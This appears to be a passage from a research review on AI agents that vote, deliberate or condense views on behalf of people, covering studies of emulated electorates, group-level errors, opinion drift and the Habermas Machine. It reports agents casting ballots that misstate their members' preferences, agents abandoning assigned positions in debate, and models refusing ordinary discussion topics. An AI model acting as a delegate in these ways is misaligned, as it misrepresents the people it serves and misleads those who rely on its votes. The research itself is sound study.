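The students voted in four formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, dividing ten points, and ranking five. The format made little difference to their collective ranking. Judging by the reported rank correlations, two formats put about 90% of project pairs in the same order on average, compared with about 86% for GPT-4 and 73% for LLaMA-2.

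The order of the list also affected the agents' votes. Reversing it reshuffled LLaMA-2's ranking, and reversing the project numbers moved some of GPT-4's least popular projects up. Each agent gave a convincing reason for its vote, so the problem showed up only in the totals. The researchers had no data on whether list order affected the students too.

Without any facts about the voters, GPT-4 favoured transport and LLaMA-2 favoured projects for children. The researchers then gave each agent a short description of one student, based on survey answers about district, interests and concern about cost. GPT-4's agreement with the students' ranking rose from about 70% of project pairs to 77%, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the agents relied too heavily on the descriptions. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects that fitted their own district and interests, and GPT-4's agents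 gave such projects a larger share.

### Too little variety

The agents' ballots were also more alike than the students'. When they could approve any number of projects, students approved between 2 and all 24, while most GPT-4 agents approved about five. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, produced more varied ballots and only slightly reduced agreement with the students' ranking. This random variety makes the electorate look more lifelike, but it doesn't help an agent represent its own member.

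*CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used the same voting data and added a second model that gives each simulated voter a personal bias. This made the votes more varied and more like the students'. Because the system draws its voters from a pool of profiles, it can estimate how a population might vote but does not represent any particular member.

Newer work still finds that simulated answers vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real ones from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. On average, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only about 24% of that of the real answers. This share varied by topic and was about 70% for answers on homosexuality in Singapore. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which digital twins varied less than people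 on 154 of 164 measures.

When agents in the same group vote too much alike, the differences between groups can look too large. Suppose the cooperative has 60 families with children, 70% of whom favour the renovation, and 40 households without children, 45% of whom favour it. The members would pass it by 60 to 40. If each agent votes the way most households of its type would, all 60 agents for families vote yes and the other 40 vote no, which gives the same total. But the difference between the groups grows from 25 points to 100, and 36 agents vote against their households' wishes.

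In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer American and international survey questions for people described only by demographic and political facts. The models reproduced overall totals fairly well, especially when asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. But the differences between groups were typically two to four times too large, and larger models did not solve the problem. For example, political views explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers about gender roles, compared with about 10% among real Americans. In at least half of the comparisons, the models also picked the wrong group as the one with the strongest views. A board that used such agents to find out which households most wanted the renovation could easily pick the wrong ones.

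### Budget votes in Aarau

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, reported better news about collective results. They ran 363 emulated elections based on three sources:

- **A city budget vote:** in 2023, 1,703 residents of Aarau, Switzerland, each divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The city had 50,000 francs to spend. The researchers built agents for the 505 voters who had also answered a survey.
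- **A survey vote:** 3,314 people in Aarau chose among five hypothetical projects, using three ballot formats.
- **US presidential elections:** about 17,000 survey respondents reported their votes in 2012, 2016 and 2020.

The agents ran on six language models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B. In Aarau, the agents could receive a voter's demographics, political interests, project preferences and views on what makes a good result. As a benchmark, the researchers trained a conventional neural network on the same information.

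To compare ballots, they took each pair of options where the voter ranked one above the other and checked whether the agent's ballot ranked them in the same order. They compared results the same way, treating every winning project as preferred to every losing one.

The agents matched 84.5% of individual choices in the US elections, 28% in the five-project survey and only 5.7% in the 33-project vote. If this score is the share of a voter's preferences that the agent reproduced, an approval ballot with five of the 33 projects picked at random would score about 13%. The agents in that vote therefore seem to have captured very little about individual voters. The neural network did 1.7% better than the language models on individual ballots and 2.9% better on results.

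The collective results agreed much more closely, but how closely depended on the rule:

- **Utilitarian greedy** funds the most popular project that the remaining budget can cover, then the next, until the money runs out.
- **Equal shares** gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that voter supports. A project wins if its supporters can cover its cost.
- **Phragmén's sequential rule** gives voters money gradually and funds a project as soon as its supporters can pay for it together.

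The agents' results agreed with the voters' by 69.9% on average under two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule. Majumdar and colleagues report that this was 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which can make agreement easier, but its advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers compared the same number of winners.

Equal shares produces stable results partly because cheap projects need few supporters. With 1,703 voters and 50,000 francs, each voter controls about 29 francs. A project costing 500 francs can win with 18 supporters if they haven't spent their money elsewhere, while one costing 25,000 francs needs at least 852. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of the voters, about 83% of the original winners still won.

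This stability makes it harder to judge the agents. If removing four voters in five changes so little, replacing voters with inaccurate agents may not change much either. A tester could fill in ballots at random, count them under the same rule and see how many of the original winning projects still win. Only agreement beyond that level would be evidence that the agents reflected the voters' preferences.

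Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether agents could make up for low turnout. They removed some voters, replaced them with agents and measured how much of the lost agreement with the full result returned:

Recovery = (agreement with agents − agreement without agents) / (1 − agreement without agents)

If removing voters cuts agreement to 80% and adding their agents raises it to 90%, the recovery is 50%. Agents recovered more of the lost agreement when they replaced people likely to abstain than when they replaced random voters. Under equal shares, the advantage reached 50% for people with low engagement. But all of these people had voted, and the researchers used survey answers to identify those who seemed likely to abstain. People who really do abstain may be harder to represent.

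### Measuring the error for each group

In October 2026, Qi and colleagues measured group errors among 3,793 voters from the 2012 US presidential election, 1,978 from 2016 and 5,141 from 2020. The data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that Majumdar and colleagues also used.

Each agent received six facts about a voter: race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. It then chose between the Democratic and Republican candidates. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. For each group *r*, the researchers calculated:

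Group error = | θ̂ᵣ − θᵣ |

Here θ̂ᵣ is the share of the group's agents that voted Democratic, and θᵣ is the share of its members who reported voting Democratic. Without the absolute value, the sign shows the direction of the error.

Suppose 14 of the 20 households on the cooperative's top floor favour the renovation. Six of their agents wrongly vote no, and the agent of one opposed household wrongly votes yes. The yes share falls from 70% to 45%, a group error of 25 points. With only 20 households, this estimate is very uncertain. The method Qi and colleagues used gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 49 points. They count a group as misrepresented only if this interval excludes zero.

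Claude matched 82–85% of individual votes in the three elections. The table shows its errors in percentage points, with a minus sign where its Democratic share was too low:

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school education or less | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| All voters (size of error only) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

For 2016, Claude's total was off by 0.1 points because its errors of about 9 points for men and for women cancelled out. Someone who checked only the total would have missed both errors.

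The errors also exaggerated the difference between men and women. Based on the 2020 figures, the real gap in Democratic support was about 5.5 points, while the emulated gap was nearly 20. Across the three elections, Claude's gender gap was about three times the real one, and Llama's was 2.3 to 3 times. Llama also underestimated the Democratic share among men and among less educated voters in every election.

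Errors by racial group were less consistent. In 2020, both models came within one point of the real Democratic share among Black voters. Among Native American voters, Claude's share was 13.5 points too high and Llama's was 13.6. These were the largest errors for any racial group that year, but the sample included only 89 Native American voters, so a single vote changes the group's share by more than a point. In 2016, none of Claude's errors for racial groups were statistically significant. A cooperative therefore can't assume that a group its agents represented well in one vote will be represented well in the next.

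### Taking facts out of the profile

To find the source of these errors, Qi and colleagues gave the models one fact about each voter at a time. When Claude was given only a voter's gender, it chose one candidate for every man and the other for every woman, which made the gender gap 18 times too large. The full profile reduced this to about 3.6 times, but Claude still gave gender too much weight.

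The researchers then removed one fact from the full profile. This table shows the average error across the relevant groups in 2020, in percentage points:

| Fact removed | Claude: before → after | Llama: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.1 → 5.4 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | 4.8 → 2.1 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Race | 4.3 → 6.1 | 4.9 → 6.9 |

Removing gender cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, and removing education cut its largest education error by 64%. For Llama, removing gender cut the largest gender error by 22%, but removing education made no significant difference to its group errors.

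Removing race made both models less fair. Without it, the Democratic share among Claude's emulated Black voters went from almost correct to 18.5 points too low. The other facts in the profile could not account for how differently racial groups voted, whereas the real difference between men and women was small and the models exaggerated it. Leaving out every sensitive fact is therefore not a safe general rule. None of the removals significantly reduced individual accuracy, so a board that checked only individual accuracy could not tell which profile was fairer.

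### Repeated runs and fairness instructions

Taking the most common of five answers for each voter did not significantly change the largest racial error for Claude or Llama, and the gender and education errors stayed much the same. Claude almost always gave the same answer in all five runs, so repeated runs could not correct its mistakes. Llama's five predictions agreed for 84–90% of voters.

Taking each member's most common answer across runs can even create an error. Suppose 60% of a group votes Democratic and the model gives each member a 60% chance of doing so. One run per member produces about the right share. But with enough runs, the most common answer for every member is Democratic, and the group's share becomes 100%. Averaging the runs avoids this. In practice, the two methods gave group shares within about 1.5 points of each other, because the runs rarely disagreed.

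Qi and colleagues also told the agents to avoid "systematically under-representing the voting preferences" of a voter's racial or ethnic community. With this instruction, Claude's largest error for any racial group rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 points in 2020. The instruction probably encouraged Claude to vote as it assumed a community would, even when its assumption was already too strong. Claude had overestimated Democratic support among Native American voters, and the instruction increased that overestimate.

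A longer version of the prompt, which separated facts about the individual from concerns about the group, reduced Llama's overall error from 8.3 to 1.9 points in 2012 and from 4.7 to 0.4 points in 2016. The error fell because Llama's agents became more Democratic overall, but the agents representing men and less educated voters were still too Republican. The researchers also changed Llama's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. This moved almost the whole simulated electorate towards the Democrats and raised the overall error in 2020 from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

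### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

Majumdar and Pournaras worked on both studies, and Qi and colleagues present their findings as complementing the earlier ones. The Aarau study measured agreement on which projects won, while the later study measured vote shares within groups. Adding up many ballots can cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that agents make repeatedly about the same group.

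Both effects can occur under equal shares. Suppose the cooperative has 10,000 euros for small projects, so each of its 100 households controls 100 euros. Twenty retired households want a garden bench that costs 1,200 euros, so it needs 12 supporters. If six of their agents fail to support it because of unrelated mistakes, 14 supporters remain and the bench can still win. If all 20 agents assume that retired people would rather have a handrail, the bench has no supporters. The other winning projects might stay the same, so the overall result would look nearly right.

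*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) likewise finds that simulating more people reduces random variation but not bias, and that better predictions of individuals do not reliably make the totals more accurate.

Changing the language model may reverse the error instead of removing it. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) compares two models on South Korea's 2025 presidential election. One overestimated support for Lee Jae-myung by 11.8 points, and the other underestimated it by 17.2. A cooperative that changes its model therefore has to measure the group errors again.

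### Old elections and short profiles

The group errors that Qi and colleagues found may not carry over to other kinds of vote. They studied a choice between two parties and excluded people who had not voted or had chosen another candidate. They also left out party identification, which would have made the votes much easier to predict. For many members of a housing cooperative, nothing would predict their vote on a roof as well as party identification predicts a vote between parties.

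The election results may also be in the models' training data, so an accurate total could come from recall and not from inference based on the voters' profiles. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 people and asked how each had probably voted in the 2021 Czech election. The best emulated results missed the parties' real vote shares by about 2.5 points on average. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the election result, its average error was 0.5 points.

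Few studies control for leaked answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* cites a review in which only one of 53 did. One solution is to simulate an election held after the model was trained. *FlockVote* (2025) used a model from April 2024 to simulate that November's US presidential election, with 1,000 agents in each of seven closely contested states. The agents gave Donald Trump six of the states, and he won all seven. This is better evidence than correctly reproducing the result of an old election, but states' results tend to move together, so it is closer to one successful prediction than to six.

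Agents built from interviews may make smaller errors about each group than agents built from six facts, since Park and colleagues found that richer data narrowed some of the accuracy gaps between groups. But agents that are equally accurate for every group can still get vote shares wrong, because their mistakes can favour yes in one group and no in another. A cooperative can check each group's vote share on a new proposal, whose result no model could have memorised.

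## Experiments in which agents deliberate and vote

The agents in the emulated electorates voted without hearing from one another. Many proposed systems let agents talk first, as the Stanford class did. Discussion can bring out facts that a lone agent would miss, but it also lets agents change one another's positions. A member may then gain or lose influence because of how their agent talks. Anthis and colleagues studied this with thousands of simulated discussions and an experiment with 746 people.

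### Measuring who got their way

Anthis and colleagues first had agents write rules for AI swarms (large groups of agents working together). The agents represented personas, imaginary people played by a language model. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in the policy of a group they had not joined 69% of the time. It is hard to tell whose preferences shaped a policy that nearly everyone accepts.

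The researchers therefore switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where extra money for one has to come from another. Each persona gave an interview to its agent and stated the budget it wanted. Five agents then held a discussion while another AI system, the Policy Writer, drafted and revised the group's budget. The main experiment covered 5,947 discussions on six topics. (Another 53 failed because a model refused to discuss biological research.)

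To see how far a persona got its way, the researchers compared its budget with the group's final one:

Similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets)

Suppose the topic is AI and privacy, and a persona and its group end up with these budgets, in percent:

| Priority | Persona | Group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for using personal data | 50 | 30 | 20 |
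| Limits on government surveillance | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Collecting less data | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Ownership of one's data | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. The formula halves the sum because each point moved from one priority to another is counted twice, and here the group moved 20 points.

For this persona, a score of 80 is only 5 points higher than an even split of 25% each would get without anyone consulting it. A better baseline is the budget of a group the persona did not join. The researchers made this comparison in a second experiment of 6,000 discussions, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models. Personas had an average similarity of 75.0 with their own group's budget and 68.8 with other groups' budgets on the same topic.

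The gain of 6.2 points is about what simple averaging would produce. If the Policy Writer had averaged the five preferred budgets, each persona would have moved the result a fifth of the way from what the other four wanted toward its own budget. That full distance is about 31 points if other groups' budgets stand in for what the other four wanted, and a fifth of it is 6.2. On average, then, the discussion gave a persona about as much influence as averaging without discussion would have.

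### Influence through style and order

The average hides large differences between agents. Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned six features to each agent, including how long its messages were and when it spoke. The table shows how much similarity changed across the full range of each feature in the Gemini experiment, calculated from the published effects:

| Feature | Change in the agent | Change in similarity |
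|---|---|---|
| Message length | from about 5 to 100 words | +3.4 |
| Cooperativeness | from 10 to 1 on a ten-point scale | +3.1 |
| Figures | from giving none to stating the persona's | +2.5 |
| Speaking order | from first to fifth | +1.8 |
| Underlying model | from the least to the most influential Gemini model | +1.3 |
| Style of argument | from personal appeals to structured logic | no significant effect |

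The main experiment, which used five models, each from a different company, showed the same pattern. The choice of model mattered more in this experiment. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

If the effects are additive, a persona whose agent wrote 5-word messages, cooperated fully, gave no figures and spoke first would have a similarity of about 69.2, barely above the 68.8 it would get from a group it had not joined. A persona whose agent had the opposite settings would reach about 79.9. The gap between these two personas is larger than the average benefit of being represented.

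This is evidence against equal representation because the researchers assigned the features at random. Personas whose agents wrote long messages did not care or know more about privacy than those whose agents wrote short ones. Swapping two agents' speaking positions or models could change the budget, unlike under majority rule, where two members can swap places without changing the result.

Anthis and colleagues point out that some people have more detailed and firmer views, which could justify some of these differences, such as a wordier or more stubborn agent. When people speak for themselves, talking at length takes effort, so it may show how much they care. But an agent will write long messages after a single instruction, and members who don't know that length helps would lose influence to those who do. In the study's human experiment, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely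 worried about people manipulating the system in this way.

A longer argument can also make an agent more likely to accept a wrong answer. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave a representative agent questions with one correct answer, along with the opinions of five other agents. Some of the five were secretly told to argue for a wrong answer. The representative became less accurate when the argument from one of these opponents grew from one sentence to several paragraphs. Most models withstood one or two opponents, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five argued for the wrong answer. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

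In the main experiment, agents instructed to overstate their personas' figures in response to the group's draft had less influence than agents that gave accurate figures. In the Gemini experiment, there was no clear difference between the two.

A cooperative could remove several of these advantages by running every agent on the same model, rotating the speaking order and capping the length of messages. Cooperativeness is harder to equalise, because a member may want an agent that refuses to compromise. The effect sizes may depend on the Policy Writer, which ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash throughout. Another model might give less weight to whoever wrote the most.

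### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. The 746 American participants each tried three processes in random order:

- **Direct discussion:** the person joined a discussion with four agents playing personas.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
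- **Single AI:** the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read mock interviews with four personas, and wrote the budget alone.

At the end, participants compared the processes on a ten-point scale and gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having an agent in a discussion better than leaving everything to one model.

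The study's summary says that pluralistic agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from one questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed 0.8 of the 1.5 points between the other two processes, or about 53%. The table below gives the differences in standard deviations, which allows a comparison across measures:

| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap closed |
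|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The final comparison gives 58% here and 53% above because one calculation uses standardised differences and the other uses rounded averages. Overall, agents closed about two-fifths to two-thirds of the satisfaction gap. They did better on fairness, with ratings that did not differ significantly from those of direct discussion.

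Participants' preferences also changed during the processes. They stated their preferred budget before and after each process, and the average change was 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after representation by an agent. Some of this change is probably the ordinary inconsistency of people answering a question twice, which can't be separated out because no group answered twice without a process in between. The difference between the two averages is harder to explain this way, and suggests that people reconsider slightly more when they take part themselves. An agent that argues faithfully for its member's opening position therefore misses any change of mind the member would have had during the discussion.

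These results don't show that the budgets matched a community's preferences. Each discussion included at most one real person's views, and the other four participants were simulated, so there was no real group whose preferences the budget could match. The main outcomes were satisfaction and perceived fairness, but people can be content with a poor result (in Project Deal, those who got worse prices rated their deals just as fair). Participants generally agreed that their agent represented their opinions accurately, but this judgment explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between using an agent and taking part directly.

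Satisfaction may conflict with equal influence. Participants with less cooperative agents were relatively more favourable to being represented, and one participant with a milder agent complained that it was "steamrolled". If members can choose how cooperative their agents are, many will have reason to choose stubborn ones, which also win more of the budget.

### Do agents hold their positions?

People change their minds during discussions, so an agent can reasonably change its position too. It fails if it moves further than its member would have, or in a different direction. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, made this comparison possible by recording discussions among 2,788 Americans in groups of four. Each person gave a private opinion on a topic such as euthanasia, chatted with the other three in turn, and gave a private opinion again. The researchers then built a digital twin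 of each person from demographic facts, the opening opinion and the reasons for it, and had the twins hold the same discussions.

The twins agreed with one another too quickly. In the test groups, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B. The twins conceded too much to whoever they were talking to. One person distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but that person's twin announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

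Where the agents end up depends partly on the model's own leaning. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated this pull from the influence of the other speaker. Leaving out some smaller terms, their equation for how an agent's opinion shifts in one round is:

Shift = α × (other agent's opinion − own opinion) + β × (model's default − own opinion)

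Here α is the strength of the other agent's influence, and β is the strength of the pull towards the model's default. Opinions run from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. Suppose two agents start at +2 and +1, the default is −1, α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. After one round, their opinions are 0.9 and 0.6. The average has fallen from 1.5 to 0.75, although neither agent argued against the statement. Without the pull towards the default, the agents would have moved closer together and their average would have stayed at 1.5.

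Brockers and colleagues fitted the full equation to discussions on twelve topics with six models. In all six, the pull towards the default explained more of the movement in opinions than any other single factor. The other speaker's influence was relatively larger in the two most capable models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, though this was partly because their opinions moved least overall.

A starting majority does not reliably protect a group from this pull. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) describes 150 simulations that began with most agents on one side. Groups that started mostly against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups leaned towards support instead. If most members of a cooperative favour a renovation, their agents could likewise turn against it during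 discussion.

The pull can also be stronger for some groups than for others. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents playing Republicans changed their attitudes more during debates than agents playing Democrats did. If the same happened with real members' agents, discussion could create a group error that wasn't in the agents' opening positions.

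Newer models differ greatly in how well they hold a position. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Five played firm supporters, such as a climate scientist, and five played firm opponents. After each round, every agent answered the same six questions, and its answers placed it on a scale from −1 to +1. In a control condition, the agents answered the questions repeatedly without discussion.

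| Model | Still on assigned side, no discussion | Still on assigned side, after discussion | Average movement, no discussion → discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 97% | 0.08 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 90% | 0.16 → 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 60% | 0.26 → 0.51 |

About 20% of the Claude Opus 5 agents crossed to the other side, which suggests that the other 20% that left their side ended exactly in the middle. An agent that passes a test on its own can therefore still move away from its member's position in a debate. The figures come from only three to five discussions per model. Agents in the control neither read others' statements nor wrote their own, so either activity could have caused the movement.

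Claude Opus 5 also ran the most influential agents in the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because those agents held discussions with agents running on four other models, and the researchers measured the final budget, not whether each agent kept its view. But a board that looked at only one of these studies might misjudge which model would serve its members best.

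Agents' opinions can also drift without discussion. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used personas with milder views, the opinions of Claude Opus 5 agents bunched together even without a discussion, and those of GPT-4.1 agents spread apart. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 108 discussions among 25 agents with a run in which the same agents saw only their own earlier messages. The variance of opinion fell by an average of 44% when agents were on their own, and in 98 of the 108 pairs it ended even lower in the discussion. In 53 discussions, every agent that still took a stance was on the same side, so the groups were often not converging on a middle position.

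Fadel and colleagues also tried three changes to the agents' instructions and to how they exchanged arguments. These mostly delayed the loss by about one round, and none stopped it. Training may work better. After Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the human discussions, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.06 instead of 0.34, close to the human fall of 0.10. The fine-tuned twins still mispredicted which individuals would change their minds. Both studies used small models, and a cooperative would need recordings of real discussions to fine-tune agents this way.

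### When a false ballot serves the member

When agents vote after a discussion, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a ballot misstating a member's preferences will sometimes get that member a better result. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether language models detect these opportunities. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model receives the ranking it should treat as its own, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking method. The researchers instruct it to vote sincerely, instruct it to get the best result it can, remind it that honest voting matters, or give it the role of an expert in voting theory.

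A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast. Five options allow 120 rankings, or 32 sets of options to approve, so the program can determine exactly whether a false ballot would have helped. A false ballot would have helped in half of the elections. The voting rules are plurality, Borda, approval voting (in which voters mark every option they accept), instant runoff and Copeland.

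This procedure distinguishes false ballots that help the voter from those that fail where another false ballot would have helped, and from those cast in elections where none could help. A voter who always votes sincerely finds none of the helpful false ballots. A voter who picks ballots at random finds 22% of them, but also votes falsely in 93% of the elections where no false ballot helps. The random voter's success rate ranges from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant runoff, so a model's results need a separate baseline for each rule.

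Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published the design and these baselines but no results from any language model. They planned to test four models but did not name them. The benchmark therefore does not yet show whether language models vote sincerely or strategically.

The closest evidence on whether agents would vote dishonestly comes from matching and auctions. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that match participants to places according to their stated preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places from first choices first, agents with full information could gain by misreporting. Under a more complicated procedure, misreporting often got agents a worse match than honest reporting would have. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), whether agents reported truthfully in auctions depended on the model. A cooperative can expect some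 agents to try casting ballots that misstate their members' preferences, and some of those attempts to hurt the members.

False ballots lower a fidelity score even when they help the agents' members. In the earlier instant-runoff example, eight agents rank B above A, their members' real favourite, so that B wins instead of C. Their members prefer B to C, but individual fidelity falls from 100% to 92%.

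Checking whether each false ballot was useful helps, but the result depends on what the tester assumes about the other ballots. Suppose the tester replaces one of the eight false ballots with a sincere one and leaves the other 99 as the agents cast them. C wins again, so the false ballot was useful in keeping C from winning. If the tester instead sets the other 99 ballots to the members' sincere rankings, C wins whatever this agent does, and the same false ballot looks useless. The benchmark's main test makes the second assumption, so it would miss agents that succeed only by acting together. A board would need to run both checks and have each agent record its member's sincere ranking before voting. Otherwise, the board could mistake an agent's misunderstanding of its member for a tactic.

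Members may also have reasons to mislead their own agents. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) finds mathematically that limits on what an agent may do can reward people for giving it untruthful instructions. Suppose a cooperative's agents always cut their members' requests by a third. A member who wants 40% of a repair fund to go to the roof would do best to ask for 60%. If she then votes honestly on a held-out ballot, an agent that recorded her request accurately would appear to have overstated her preference by 20 percentage points.

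## Tests of AI systems that condense what members say

Instead of using personal agents, the cooperative could ask each member to write a paragraph about the renovation and have an AI system turn the paragraphs into one statement for the board to act on. Checking that statement is harder than checking a vote. A ballot lists its options in advance, so a tester can compare the agents' choice with the members'. But the system could write almost any statement, and no member has ranked all the possible ones.

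There is also no correct answer to check a statement against. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave three-person groups a hiring task that did have one, since one candidate was best by the rules of the task. When a language model summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose that candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without help. A statement about a renovation can't be scored this way, so testers mostly ask whether people like it. But people may like a statement because it is vague. "We want a well-kept building at a fair cost" might please all 100 households without helping the board decide whether to replace the windows.

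### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran the founding experiments on such systems, with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
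2. The Habermas Machine drafted group statements, and the participants rated and ranked them.
3. The participants wrote critiques of the winning statement.
4. The machine drafted revised statements, and the participants ranked those.
5. The participants chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The machine consists of two fine-tuned language models. One writes many candidate statements, and the other predicts from each person's written opinion how that person would rank them. The system uses the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule, to combine the predicted rankings, and shows people only the statements that do best. How faithfully those statements reflect people's views is therefore limited by how accurate the predictions are.

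To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants agreed with them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. However, the mediators were amateurs, and the comparison covered only first drafts, without critiques. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

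The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have favoured the revision because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revisions that used the critiques against revisions that ignored them. The revisions that used the critiques still ranked higher.

### Whose views the statements carried

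Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the minority in each group influenced the text. They converted every opinion and statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then placed each on a line running from disagreement to agreement. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to their share, and the revised statements gave them 36%, more than their share.

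The first draft probably leaned towards the majority and drew more criticism from the minority. Someone who wants strictly proportional influence would count the minority's extra weight in the revised statements as an error, although participants liked those statements better. The measure is also coarse, since an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in where participants said they stood. Nor can it show whether the statement kept the minority's reasons.

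The process also changed people's views. Within groups, the gap between the share of people who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed widened by about eight percentage points. In a control experiment, people who only read one another's opinions did not converge. A final statement may therefore match what members want partly because members moved towards it.

In two-thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. In 60% of rounds, they said their view had not changed. So in at least a quarter of rounds, participants preferred the machine-written statement to their own even though they reported no change of view. The statement may have expressed their view better than they could, or it may have been vague enough to fit several views.

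*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes a related criticism, calling the result "underdetermined" because participants' rankings cannot distinguish a group that reasoned its way to common ground from one that received a framing everybody could accept. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* objects that the design overvalues agreement and reduces participation to writing and rating opinions in private. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even if it doesn't fully match their view. That can be a good reason to accept a decision, but it makes endorsement weaker evidence of what people prefer.

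### Repeating the experiment and scaling it up

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, and found similar endorsement and a similar rise in agreement. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Good arguments could cause such a shift, but so could a lean in the language model. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of the statements and the movement in opinion, but their estimate pointed towards a link and was too imprecise to rule one out.

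*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reran the machine's method with a newer open model, Gemma 2 9B, and had language models score the results. Adding more candidate statements did not clearly help. The method scored 15.54 with one candidate, and therefore no election, and 15.55 with fifty, where lower is better. But in the original experiments, the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. The quality of the predicted votes might explain the difference. Tessler and colleagues had trained their vote predictor on real participants' rankings, and it outperformed a much larger model without that training.

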